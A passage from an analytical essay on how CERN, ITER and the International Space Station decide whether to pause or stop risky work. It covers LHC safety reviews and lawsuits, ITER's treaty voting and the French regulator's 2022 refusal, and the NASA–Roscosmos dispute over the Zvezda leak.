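A member can withdraw by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of the following calendar year. A country that gave notice in March 2027 would remain a member until the end of 2028. CERN dissolves if its members agree to end it or if fewer than five remain.

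CERN's Convention has no article on dangerous work. Once the Council has approved a programme, the work continues by default, and anyone who thinks it is dangerous has to obtain an order to stop it.

### CERN reviews its own collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel under the Swiss–French border. Before it started, some people feared its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would slowly swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

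CERN's management commissioned two safety reviews. The first came out in 2003, with the physicist Jean-Paul Blaizot as first author. The second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), describes the first panel as independent experts. Nobody called the second group independent. Johnson (2009), in the law article *The Black Hole Case*, writes that all five of its members belonged to CERN's theory division, although the 2008 review lists one of them at a Russian institute.

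The 2003 report relied mainly on a prediction by Stephen Hawking that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Nobody has observed this, and in 2004 the physicist William Unruh questioned the theory behind it. The 2008 review still predicted that black holes would evaporate but put more weight on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed, without destroying it. That is equivalent to running the LHC's entire planned programme about a hundred thousand times.

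This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop the fast black holes. They found eight white dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, with suitable mass, age and magnetic fields. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, these stars should have been destroyed long ago.

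Mangano was also one of the five reviewers, so he helped judge a safety case that rested largely on his own paper. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, then endorsed the review, and only after that did the public see the papers. Committees of the American Physical Society and the UK's Institute of Physics later added their support.

Johnson noticed that the conclusions grew more certain with each document. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the review found "no conceivable danger", and the Scientific Policy Committee wrote that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. The later documents added no evidence about black holes that would justify the stronger wording.

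### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first half of the sum covers the case in which the argument holds, and the second half covers the case in which it contains a serious mistake. In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand:

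P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second half of the sum. Calculating a smaller risk for the first half would hardly lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With that figure in the first half, the total is still one in a million.

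One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess at the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also describe a case in physics, where two researchers noticed a gap in an American collider's safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The researchers corrected for this and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

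The example supports both sides, because experts missed a flaw in an important safety argument but the collider turned out to be safe anyway. The chance of disaster if the argument fails, P(X|not A), therefore matters most, and nobody knows how to estimate it. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

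The best reply is that the LHC's safety does not depend on one argument. If three arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, all three will fail together only once in a billion cases. The second half of the sum then falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues accept that Giddings and Mangano's paper works somewhat like this:

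- Several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would decay.
- If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

The first two arguments partly depend on each other, in a way that helps the case for safety. According to Ellis and colleagues, a black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to the one that makes it evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, black holes probably keep their charge, and the second argument applies.

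The people who assessed the risk were less independent than the arguments they used. Ord and colleagues recommended having one team assess a risk while another tries to show that it is real. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, took on the second role without being asked. He argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs, and he suggested raising the collider's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano answered another of his arguments within 19 days but had not answered the one about white dwarfs when Johnson wrote in 2009.

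An accident then led CERN to do roughly what Plaga had proposed. An electrical fault in September 2008 put the LHC out of action for more than a year, and CERN decided to restart it at no more than half its design energy. John Ellis, a member of the review group, had told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the collider working. Running it would not have answered the critics, because some of the black holes they warned of would take many years to grow large enough to notice.

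### Why the courts did not intervene

Opponents sued in several countries. A Swiss case failed in 2008 because CERN's treaties give it immunity from legal proceedings in its host countries. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho tried to reach CERN indirectly by suing the US government, which had helped fund the collider. The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected Wagner's claim in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), ruling that a speculative fear was not an injury and that the United States, as only an observer on the Council, had no control over CERN.

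A German woman living in Zurich asked the courts to make Germany's government press CERN to limit the collider's energy. Her target was more promising because Germany was a CERN member. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), held that the state may take part in a project only if scientists can rule out, for practical purposes, a disaster of apocalyptic scale. If experts cannot fully exclude such a disaster and there is a plausible way for it to happen, the state must take precautions or stay out.

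She still lost. The court found that she was "unable to give a coherent account" of the danger, as quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). It was not enough to point out that nobody had disproved a theory. The judges also held that the government should weigh scientific disputes and that courts should only check whether it had done so responsibly.

The German government was relying on the prevailing scientific opinion, and much of the detailed safety work behind that opinion came from CERN. A later ruling in North Rhine-Westphalia cited CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports directly, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. None of these courts commissioned its own scientific assessment, although it is reasonable for judges to avoid settling questions in particle physics.

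### Closing LEP while it was seeing something

CERN had shut down a large collider eight years earlier, for reasons unrelated to danger. The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) used the tunnel that now houses the LHC, and CERN had planned to close it in September 2000. That summer its detectors recorded a few events that might have been signs of the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle connected with how other particles get their mass. CERN extended the run by about a month.

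By 3 November the odds that chance alone had produced the signal were about 2 in 1,000, according to Physics World's *CERN split over collider closure* (2000). Physicists normally want about 3 in 10 million before they announce a discovery. One of CERN's committees gave LEP an even chance of reaching that standard if it ran for another year. But that would have delayed the LHC and cost about 100 million Swiss francs, partly in penalties to building contractors. Maiani and Cashmore, who had been CERN's Director-General and research director at the time, later put the cost at 120 million in *Higgs10* (2022).

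Luciano Maiani consulted the committee for LEP's experiments, the Research Board and the Scientific Policy Committee. Physics World reported that none of the three could agree. The Research Board split nine to nine, with one abstention, according to an unconfirmed account in the New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics*. Maiani and Cashmore remember the verdicts as "not conclusive". Both versions could be true, since members could have agreed that the evidence was inconclusive and still disagreed about whether to gather more.

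Maiani and his directors decided to close LEP. Technical staff learned of it from a press release, and the staff association, which represented more than 70 per cent of employees, protested that he had acted "on the sly". Supporters of LEP hoped that the member states would overrule him. A committee of the Council met on 17 November and could not agree either. In a statement quoted in CERN Courier's *The final curtain falls on LEP* (2001), it backed Maiani "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme".

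CERN's existing programme was to close LEP, so the collider closed by default when its supporters did not get approval to keep it running.

In 2012 physicists found the Higgs boson at the LHC, with a mass of about 125 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle mass). LEP's events had pointed to about 115 GeV, so another year of running LEP would have meant investigating a false signal, though nobody could have known this in 2000.

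### Ending cooperation with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its institutes took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. The Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* adds that CERN scientists stopped sitting on the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutions, and that Russians and Belarusians stopped sitting on CERN's.

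Ending the cooperation took much longer. The agreements with Russia and Belarus ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave written notice at least six months before they expired. In a June 2022 resolution, the Council said it intended to let both lapse in 2024 but promised to keep watching events (CERN (2022)). Courthouse News reported that Fabiola Gianotti, the Director-General, described this as "leaving the door ajar".

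In December 2023 the Council made its final decision to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). The deadline for giving Belarus notice was 27 December, so the Council had waited almost as long as it could. If it had failed to agree, the agreement with Belarus would have renewed for another five years, whereas the default in the LEP case had helped to close the experiment.

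CERN made two main exceptions. It continued to work with Russian scientists employed by institutes in other countries, and it kept its ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, which Physics Today describes as a focus of both hope and controversy.

Russia had no vote on any of these decisions. A member state would have been harder to remove, because the Convention allows expulsion only for failing to meet obligations under it. After the agreements ended, research at the LHC continued without the Russian institutes.

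### Who could have stopped the LHC

The Director-General could probably have delayed the LHC's start. Dismissing him would have taken the votes of 14 of the 20 member states, so seven could have kept him in office. But he would have been in a weaker position than Maiani, who was carrying out the approved plan when the Council failed to agree. Delaying the LHC would have meant departing from the approved plan, and a divided Council might well have told him to start it.

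The Council had clearer authority. A temporary halt looks like a question of scientific or technical policy, which would have needed 11 votes. Giving up the collider for good would probably have counted as changing a programme and needed 14. Seven members could also have blocked the annual budget, which needs two-thirds of the votes. Neither the Convention nor its financial protocol specifies what the laboratory may spend if no budget passes, so it is unclear how soon blocking it would have stopped the beams.

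Nobody outside CERN had comparable power. Even if the German woman had won her case, the court could only have told her government how to use its influence, which included one vote in 20. A country's withdrawal would have taken at least a year to take effect, and sixteen countries would have had to leave before CERN dissolved. Helen Gillmor, the judge who first dismissed the Hawaii case, wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics. For the LHC, that meant persuading the governments on CERN's Council, whose main scientific adviser had already described the safety case as proof that the collider was safe.

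## ITER: treaty votes, the host state's safety law and the terms of leaving

Opponents of the LHC found no outside authority that would stop it, but France's nuclear safety regulator can keep ITER's builders from passing certain stages. In January 2022 it refused to let them start assembling the core of the reactor.

ITER is meant to show that nuclear fusion, which releases heat by joining the nuclei of light atoms, could work as a source of energy. It will fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, in a gas at more than 100 million degrees Celsius. Magnets will hold the gas away from the walls of a ring-shaped steel chamber called the vacuum vessel. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d’information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), the goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the power used to heat the gas, for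 more than six minutes. Tritium is radioactive, and fusion releases neutrons that make the surrounding steel radioactive too. The danger is therefore mainly to workers and neighbours, whereas the LHC's critics feared for the whole planet.

ITER's seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, which belongs through Euratom, its atomic energy community. Euratom bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the others 9.1 per cent each, mostly by making parts of the machine. Their treaty, the ITER Agreement, came into force on 25 October 2007.

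### A pause by vote, an end by unanimity

Representatives of the members sit on the ITER Council, which normally meets twice a year. Article 6 of the Agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires unanimity for some decisions, including the total budget, changes to how members share the costs, the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members. On other matters, the members must try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they hold a weighted vote.

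The Agreement leaves the voting weights to the Council's rules of procedure. The negotiators' April 2006 draft of those rules, attached to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), has one set of weights for construction and another for operation. The Council could have changed these weights before adopting its rules.

| | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 3 votes | 6 votes |
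| Japan and the United States | 1 vote each | 3 votes each |
| China, India, Russia and South Korea | 1 vote each | 2 votes each |
| Votes needed | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20, from at least four members |
| Smallest groups that can pass a decision | Euratom and any three others, or all six others | Euratom and any three others, or any five others |

The European Commission explained that the voting weights reflect members' contributions without letting any single member dominate. Euratom pays almost half the construction cost but has only a third of the votes in that phase, so it can't block an ordinary decision alone.

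The Agreement has no article on pausing the work. A halt of a few months would probably count as a change to the annual programme, which the Council can approve by weighted vote. During construction, four members could carry that vote if Euratom was one of them. Ending the project early is much harder because Article 24 requires all seven parties to agree and to allow the time and money to shut the reactor down safely.

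A member that opposed a pause could argue that it requires a unanimous vote. The list of unanimous decisions ends with "such other powers as may be necessary" to carry out ITER's work, and the member could claim that this covers an order to halt. Delays are also expensive, and a pause long enough to push ITER beyond its agreed total budget would need every member's approval for the extra money.

Council decisions on issues related to Article 14, which covers health, safety, licensing and the environment, need the agreement of the host party, Euratom. The six other members could outvote Euratom on a pause to save money, but perhaps not on a pause to comply with French safety rules. This makes some sense, because the reactor is in Europe and Europeans would suffer most from an accident. But a host that wanted work to continue could also use the veto to block a pause.

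Withholding money would be a slow way to stop ITER. Under the draft financial rules, if the Council failed to adopt an annual budget, ITER could at first commit up to a quarter of the previous year's amount, plus another twelfth for each month that passed. After nine months it could have committed as much as in the whole of the previous year.

### The deadline of 2036

The default outcome will change later in ITER's life, because the 35-year Agreement expires in October 2042 unless the Council extends it. The Agreement reserves its last five years for making the reactor safe to dismantle, unless France accepts a shorter period. An extension can last up to ten years and requires a unanimous Council decision by October 2036, six years before the Agreement expires.

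When the members signed the treaty, they expected ten years of construction and twenty of operation. The project is now far behind, and a plan announced in June 2024 schedules the first fusion of deuterium with deuterium for 2035, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Without an extension, the shutdown period would begin about two years later, in October 2037. All seven members must agree either to terminate the treaty early or to extend it, so a single member can block an early termination now but could also end the project by refusing an extension in 2036.

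So a government with doubts about ITER would gain most of its power near the end, after the members had paid for the machine. The extension would also cover a whole decade of research, so vetoing it would be a clumsy response to one dangerous experiment.

### French law applies despite ITER's immunity

Like CERN, ITER has legal immunities in its members' territories, but under Article 12 of the Agreement these immunities do not reduce its duty to obey the French laws covered by Article 14. These laws deal with public and workplace health and safety, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear substances, environmental protection and protection against malicious acts.

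The Agreement makes the Director-General responsible for safety and for the organisational measures needed to comply with these laws. The Director-General may not take instructions from any government, but ITER must still obey French safety law, so the Council cannot lawfully vote to ignore a refusal by the French regulator. The Director-General manages the daily work and could presumably halt a dangerous operation without waiting for the Council. Even an extraordinary Council meeting would take time to arrange, because the draft rules require members to receive the documents ten days in advance.

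The other six governments accepted the risk that France might change its rules during the project. In return, the negotiators agreed that Euratom would pay for any large increase in construction costs caused by significant changes to French regulations after ITER first applied for its licence. This commitment does not cover changes that follow international standards. It protects the other members but gives European governments a financial reason to dislike stricter rules. The arrangement depends on the regulator being able to make unpopular decisions without asking the ministries that fund ITER.

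### The refusal of January 2022

France authorised the creation of the ITER facility by decree in November 2012. A year later the French nuclear safety regulator, ASN (called ASNR since 2025), set a hold point requiring ITER to get the regulator's consent before assembling the tokamak, the ring-shaped reactor. This was the third hold point since construction began. ITER applied for consent on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to examine the application.

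A week before the deadline, on 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) told ITER that it could not lift the hold point and that assembly could not begin. Its letter listed several problems:

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the facility's design allowed for.
- ITER's maps of future radiation levels did not demonstrate that workers would be protected. In particular, they did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time.
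- The radiation shields did not yet have a final design, although their weight affected the structure supporting the tokamak.
- ITER's model of the building left out recent design changes, an extreme earthquake and damage that had already occurred. The concrete base slab had come away from some of the bearings that protect it against earthquakes.
- The first two sections of the vacuum vessel to reach the site were slightly the wrong shape, so the planned methods of welding them and checking the welds might not work.

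Fixing one of these problems could worsen another. More shielding would reduce workers' exposure to radiation but add weight to a slab whose strength ITER had not yet fully demonstrated. ASN recognised that ITER might struggle to meet both requirements, and asked it to explain how it would resolve any conflict and how that would affect the reactor's operation.

ITER had not shown the reactor to be safe, and that was enough for the regulator, ASN. Unlike the German woman who challenged the LHC, ASN did not have to explain how a disaster might happen. It could demand proof of safety partly because of a condition it had set in 2014. When it allowed ITER to pour the concrete under the tokamak, it required a later check that the equipment would not overload the slab.

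ASN also urged ITER not to make any hard-to-reverse changes to the misshapen sections. It recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, before ITER applied again.

### The defects found later that year

Some work on the site continued after the refusal. In February 2022 ITER explained that the irreversible step would be welding the first two sections together, and that it could keep preparing sections and lowering them into the pit where the reactor would stand. It reported no effect on the assembly schedule so far and hoped to give the regulator its main answers by mid-year. In May it lowered the first complete module, a vessel section with its magnets and heat shield, into the pit.

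ITER then found cracks in some of the pipes that cool the heat shields. Manufacturers had welded about 23 kilometres of this piping to the shields, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). ITER had hoped to correct the shape of the first section inside the pit. But workers could reach the pipes only by taking the module apart, and Pietro Barabaschi, the new Director-General, concluded that they had "no other solution but to remove it", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. ITER put assembly of the vessel on hold. It took the module out the following year, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs*.

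The hold point guaranteed that nobody could weld the first two sections while their shape was in dispute, however much pressure there was to keep to the schedule. But ASN may not deserve credit for keeping ITER from welding a faulty module into place. Its letter warned about the shape of the sections but did not mention the cracked pipes. The second module was also months from completion in February 2022, so ITER might have found the cracks before it could weld anything.

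The repairs took years. Workers built up the edges of the misshapen sections with weld metal and machined them back to the right shape. By the end of 2025 they had repaired every section delivered since 2022, and manufacturers had finished repairing or replacing the heat-shield panels, according to the ITER Organization.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the delay the regulator caused. Under the old schedule, ITER would have produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in December 2025 and started using deuterium and tritium in 2035. Under the newer plan, it would reach only deuterium–deuterium fusion in 2035. Nuclear News attributes the new schedule to the COVID-19 pandemic, uncertainty over Russia's war in Ukraine, and the defects. ITER would have had to stop because of the cracked pipes even if ASN had given its consent.

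### Seven modules in the pit

Assembly has since sped up. ITER had three modules in the pit by the end of 2025. It installed the sixth in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the seventh followed on 25–26 November and that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027.

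ITER could put the modules in place without passing the hold point. ASNR's report on 2025 confirms that joining them into a vessel still requires the regulator's authorisation, and that ITER planned to submit a new application during 2026, more than four years after the refusal. Each module in the pit makes another refusal more expensive. The German government faced a similar difficulty when it reviewed the LOHAFEX experiment after the ship had sailed. ITER has shown it can lift a module out again, but removing nine would be a much larger task.

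ITER also wants to start demonstrating safety in stages, using what it learns in each phase of operation to justify the next. In 2022 the regulator asked for a finalised design and a complete set of safety demonstrations before assembly, but ITER has since had difficulty producing a conclusive safety case for the reactor's whole life. A staged case is reasonable for a machine nobody has built before, and early experiments can run with far less radiation than later ones. The members could, though, end up with a finished reactor that never gets permission for its most ambitious experiments. ASNR's *ASN Annual report 2024* stated that the regulator was still waiting for conclusive information before judging whether the effects of the changes were acceptable. A year later ASNR found that ITER was not paying enough attention to the combined impact of its many technical changes.

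The regulator has made one concession. In *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), dated 14 April, ASNR agreed to ITER's March 2025 request to exempt the vacuum vessel from the rules for nuclear pressure equipment. It reasoned that magnetic forces will strain the vessel's walls far more than the pressure of the cooling water will. Instead, ITER must hire an approved outside body to inspect the vessel's manufacture and installation, and must set a limit on acceptable flaws in the welds. The hold point remains. The ITER Organization (2026) reported in June that the Council welcomed the decision because it would save time and money.

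ITER can challenge some of the regulator's decisions before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the April decision gave it two months to do so. The regulator can refuse consent until ITER meets French safety requirements, but it cannot stop the project for being a poor use of money or for any danger those requirements do not cover.

### Leaving, and what a member still owes

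The United States withdrew from ITER before construction began. It had been designing the reactor with Euratom, Japan and Russia in the 1990s, but left after Congress cut off the funding late in the decade. The other three went on to complete a smaller, cheaper design in 2001. The United States returned in February 2003, joining the construction negotiations at the same time as China. Canada left those negotiations in December 2003, and they continued without it.

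Members could leave fairly easily while the reactor was only a design, but Article 26 of the Agreement makes it much harder. No member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, and Euratom can never leave. The partners in the International Space Station, by contrast, can withdraw at any time with a year's notice.

If Japan gave notice on 1 March 2027, the notice would be valid because the ten-year ban on withdrawal ended in October 2017. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the year of notice, and the draft financial rules define the financial year as the calendar year. Japan would therefore remain a member for another 22 months, until 31 December 2028. It would still owe its full contribution to construction, one-eleventh of the total, but nothing towards decommissioning the reactor, because ITER would not yet be operating.

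If Japan left after operation began, it would also owe part of the decommissioning cost. The negotiators put Japan's share at 13 per cent, or about €69 million at 2001 prices. They agreed that a departing member would pay only the part that had built up by the date it left.

These terms protect the members who stay. They also make withdrawal a weak way to protest against a danger, because a government that leaves must keep paying for the machine it objects to and loses its vote on how to run it. A member's best chance of stopping the project by leaving would come before it had delivered a part that nobody else was making. Even then, the negotiators' terms required a member that failed to supply a part to pay for ITER to obtain it. The United States, for example, was the sole supplier of the central solenoid, the tall magnet in the middle of the reactor, but it delivered the last pieces in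 2025 and no longer has this influence.

The other members also cannot force a country out, because the ITER Agreement has no article on expulsion. Russia was only an observer at CERN, but it is a full member of ITER and would have to ratify any amendment that added such an article. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still had a role in ITER in September 2026 despite EU sanctions.

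The host has the fewest options for leaving. If the other six members withdrew one after another, Euratom would still be bound by the treaty, and France would still have to dismantle whatever had been built on the site.

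## The International Space Station: consensus, NASA's final say and partners who may leave

A partner can leave the International Space Station with a year's notice, and the station's treaty does not make it pay its full share of the construction cost, as a member leaving ITER must. The station also has no host state whose regulator could stop the work. It is a 420-tonne laboratory about 400 kilometres above the Earth, continuously occupied since November 2000. The five partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of eleven European countries acting together through the European Space Agency (ESA). Their modules are joined in a single structure, so a failure in one partner's module could kill another partner's astronauts.

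This has been a practical worry since 2019, when a Russian module began to leak air. NASA, which manages the station as a whole, disagrees with its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, about how dangerous the leak is.

### Three layers of agreement

The top layer of the station's legal framework is a 1998 treaty between the partner governments, whose text is in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Below it are four memoranda of understanding, one between NASA and each of the other partners' agencies or governments. The third layer is a set of working arrangements on matters such as how the agencies compensate each other for services. Each layer must comply with the one above it. Only NASA is a party to all four memoranda, but it cannot change another agency's rights under any of them without that agency's written consent.

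Article 7 of the treaty makes consensus the goal and leaves the memoranda to settle how deadlocks are resolved. Under NASA's memorandum with Russia, the *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998), a board with a representative from each partner coordinates the station's operation and use. NASA's representative chairs the board, and if it cannot reach consensus in the time available, "the Chairman is authorized to take decisions". The other four partners therefore cannot outvote NASA even if they all agree, though NASA's power varies with the subject.

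| Subject | Who decides if the partners disagree | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and using the station | NASA, as chair of the board | During consultations, a partner may decline to carry out the decision in its own modules |
| Political issues, such as letting an outside country use a module | Nobody; the partners keep consulting | An outside user needs the agreement of all the partners |
| Overall safety requirements | NASA, after working with the partners | Each partner writes detailed rules for its own modules, at least as strict as NASA's, and certifies that it has met them |
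| An emergency for which no procedure exists | NASA, if there is no time to consult or reach consensus | NASA must follow a process agreed in advance |

A partner's right to hold back can last a long time, because disputes go first to senior officials and then to the heads of the agencies, and the memorandum sets no deadline for either step. Meanwhile the other partners can carry out the decision in their own modules, because under Article 5 of the treaty each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the modules it registers and over its own citizens on board, subject to the other rules. NASA's final say is therefore strongest in the American modules and weakest in the Russian ones.

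A partner can also reduce its contribution without formally leaving. Article 15 makes every partner's financial obligations depend on "the availability of appropriated funds". A government must do its best to get the money and warn the others if it can't. Under the memorandum, if a partner fails to do its share of the work, the others meet to discuss it and may cut that partner's right to use the station.

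Lawsuits would put little pressure on a careless partner either. The governments have waived almost all claims against one another for damage during station activities. If a crack in a Russian module destroyed an American one, the United States could not normally claim compensation unless someone had caused the damage through wilful misconduct.

### A leak that two agencies judge differently

The leak began in September 2019 in a short tunnel that connects Russia's Zvezda module to a port for Progress cargo ships. Space Daily's *A Russian module called Zvezda has been venting the space station's air* (2026) reports that the tunnel was at one point losing 1.7 kilograms of air a day, and that NASA's auditors rate the leak as the station's highest open safety risk.

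Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who chairs NASA's advisory committee on the station, described the disagreement in November 2024. Russian engineers thought that small vibrations had weakened the metal and that it was safe to carry on. NASA's engineers suspected several causes acting together and feared that the tunnel could fail catastrophically. Neither side could prove its case to the other.

A year and a half later, in April 2026, Cabana reported that the engineers had narrowed the cause to two candidates, according to SpaceNews' *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*. One was metal fatigue from pump vibration, and the other was environmentally assisted cracking, in which substances around a metal help cracks grow. The agencies still did not agree on how serious the consequences might be.

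Russia operated the tunnel and believed it was safe, so it stayed in use by default. NASA had to persuade Russia to be more careful, because nobody had the power over the tunnel that France's nuclear regulator has over ITER's assembly.

The agencies did agree on several precautions. Cosmonauts seal cracks when they find them and keep the tunnel closed unless they are loading or unloading a cargo ship. Whenever the tunnel is open, the crew closes a hatch between the Russian and American parts of the station, and NASA's astronauts stay on the American side, where the hatch would protect them if the tunnel burst. Russia could accept this without admitting that the tunnel was dangerous, which probably made agreement easier.

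A precaution that depended on Russia operating the tunnel differently worked less well. In August 2025 the agencies signed a protocol to lower the air pressure in the tunnel when nobody was using it, which reduces the strain on the metal. Eight months later, Cabana said the lower pressure was "not always being adhered to" and that NASA was still concerned about how long the tunnel stayed pressurised.

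### The morning of 5 June 2026

In March 2026 a NASA official told Congress that the leaks had stopped, but they returned at the beginning of June. While the crew was handling cargo from a Progress ship, Roscosmos found that the tunnel was losing two pounds (0.9 kilograms) of air a day. It decided to cut away a bracket on the morning of Friday 5 June so that cosmonauts could inspect a suspected crack behind it. NASA thought the cutting method could increase the risk to the surrounding structure.

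At 9:03 a.m. Washington time, NASA's mission control told five of the seven people on board to shelter in the Dragon capsule, which could take them back to Earth. The five were three NASA astronauts, one ESA astronaut and Andrey Fedyaev, a Russian cosmonaut who had arrived in the Dragon. *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks* (Billings, 2026) reports that NASA told its astronauts to prepare for a possible evacuation. The other two crew members, both cosmonauts, stayed in the station to do the repair and could escape in a Soyuz capsule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026).

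About two hours later, NASA announced that Roscosmos had paused the repair to take more measurements, and the five returned to work. Roscosmos had found two possible leaks and quickly sealed one, according to Interfax's *Two air leaks detected in ISS' Russian segment* (2026). It said there was no threat to the crew or the station's systems. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist quoted in Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026), was less sure. He called a sudden, catastrophic growth of a small crack "unlikely but not impossible".

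NASA could move the crew without Russia's agreement. It could also delay flights to the station, as it had done a year earlier with a private mission, apparently to check whether recent repairs had worked. NASA gave no sign that it had tried to forbid cutting the bracket, and the memorandum leaves unclear whether it could have. NASA may decide when the board is deadlocked or when an emergency leaves no time to agree. But Russia controls its own module and may decline to carry out a board decision there while the two sides consult. The clause allowing this protects a partner that refuses to do something, but it is less clear whether it protects one that insists on doing something NASA considers dangerous.

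Even a clear legal right might not have helped, because the work was being done by cosmonauts in a Russian module, under mission control in Moscow. Sending everyone else to the capsule may have put some pressure on Roscosmos by showing publicly how seriously NASA took the risk. But in its statement, NASA attributes the pause only to the need for more data.

### Fast in an emergency, slow on everything else

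The station's rules work best when someone has to act within minutes. A single commander is responsible for the crew's safety and has authority from all the partners to enforce safety and rescue procedures. Mission controls in Houston and Moscow can give instructions at any hour. The agencies also prepare procedures for foreseeable emergencies, so responding to a fire, for example, doesn't require a board meeting.

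None of these people can decide whether to end the programme or permanently stop using a module. Those decisions require agreement between agencies, and often between governments. On 5 June NASA moved five people within minutes, but by then it had been arguing with Roscosmos about the severity of the cracks for at least a year and a half. A project can therefore be very good at getting people out of danger and still leave the source of the danger in place for years.

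In mid-July the agencies had still not resolved the leak or agreed on how serious it was. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that the heads of NASA and Roscosmos discussed the leak when they met that month at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. By October, Russian officials were talking about using the station until 2032.

### A year's notice

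Article 28 of the treaty (reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, in *Article 28 Withdrawal*, 1998) allows a government to give written notice at any time and leave at least a year later. If Japan gave notice on 1 March 2027, it could leave on 1 March 2028, ten months earlier than under ITER's rules. A single European country can also leave, but this would not change Europe's obligations as a partner.

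During the notice period, the partners must try to agree on terms that keep the station running, but the article does not delay the withdrawal if they fail.

Canada has a stricter duty. It supplied the station's robotic arm, and the treaty calls its contribution essential. If Canada leaves, it must ensure the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and must quickly hand over any hardware, drawings, software, spare parts and tools that the United States requests. The two governments must also negotiate a withdrawal agreement. If that agreement transfers equipment the station needs to the United States, the United States must pay Canada adequate compensation.

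Article 28 puts no such duty on Russia, although the station depends on Russia at least as much. The memorandum makes Russia responsible for raising the station's orbit, which slowly decays because of drag from thin air, and for helping to keep the station pointing the right way. The treaty may omit this duty because the partners signed an earlier version in 1988, five years before they invited Russia to join. In any case, a duty to hand over drawings and spare parts would be of limited use for modules that controllers in Moscow operate with Russian fuel.

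### Russia announces that it will leave

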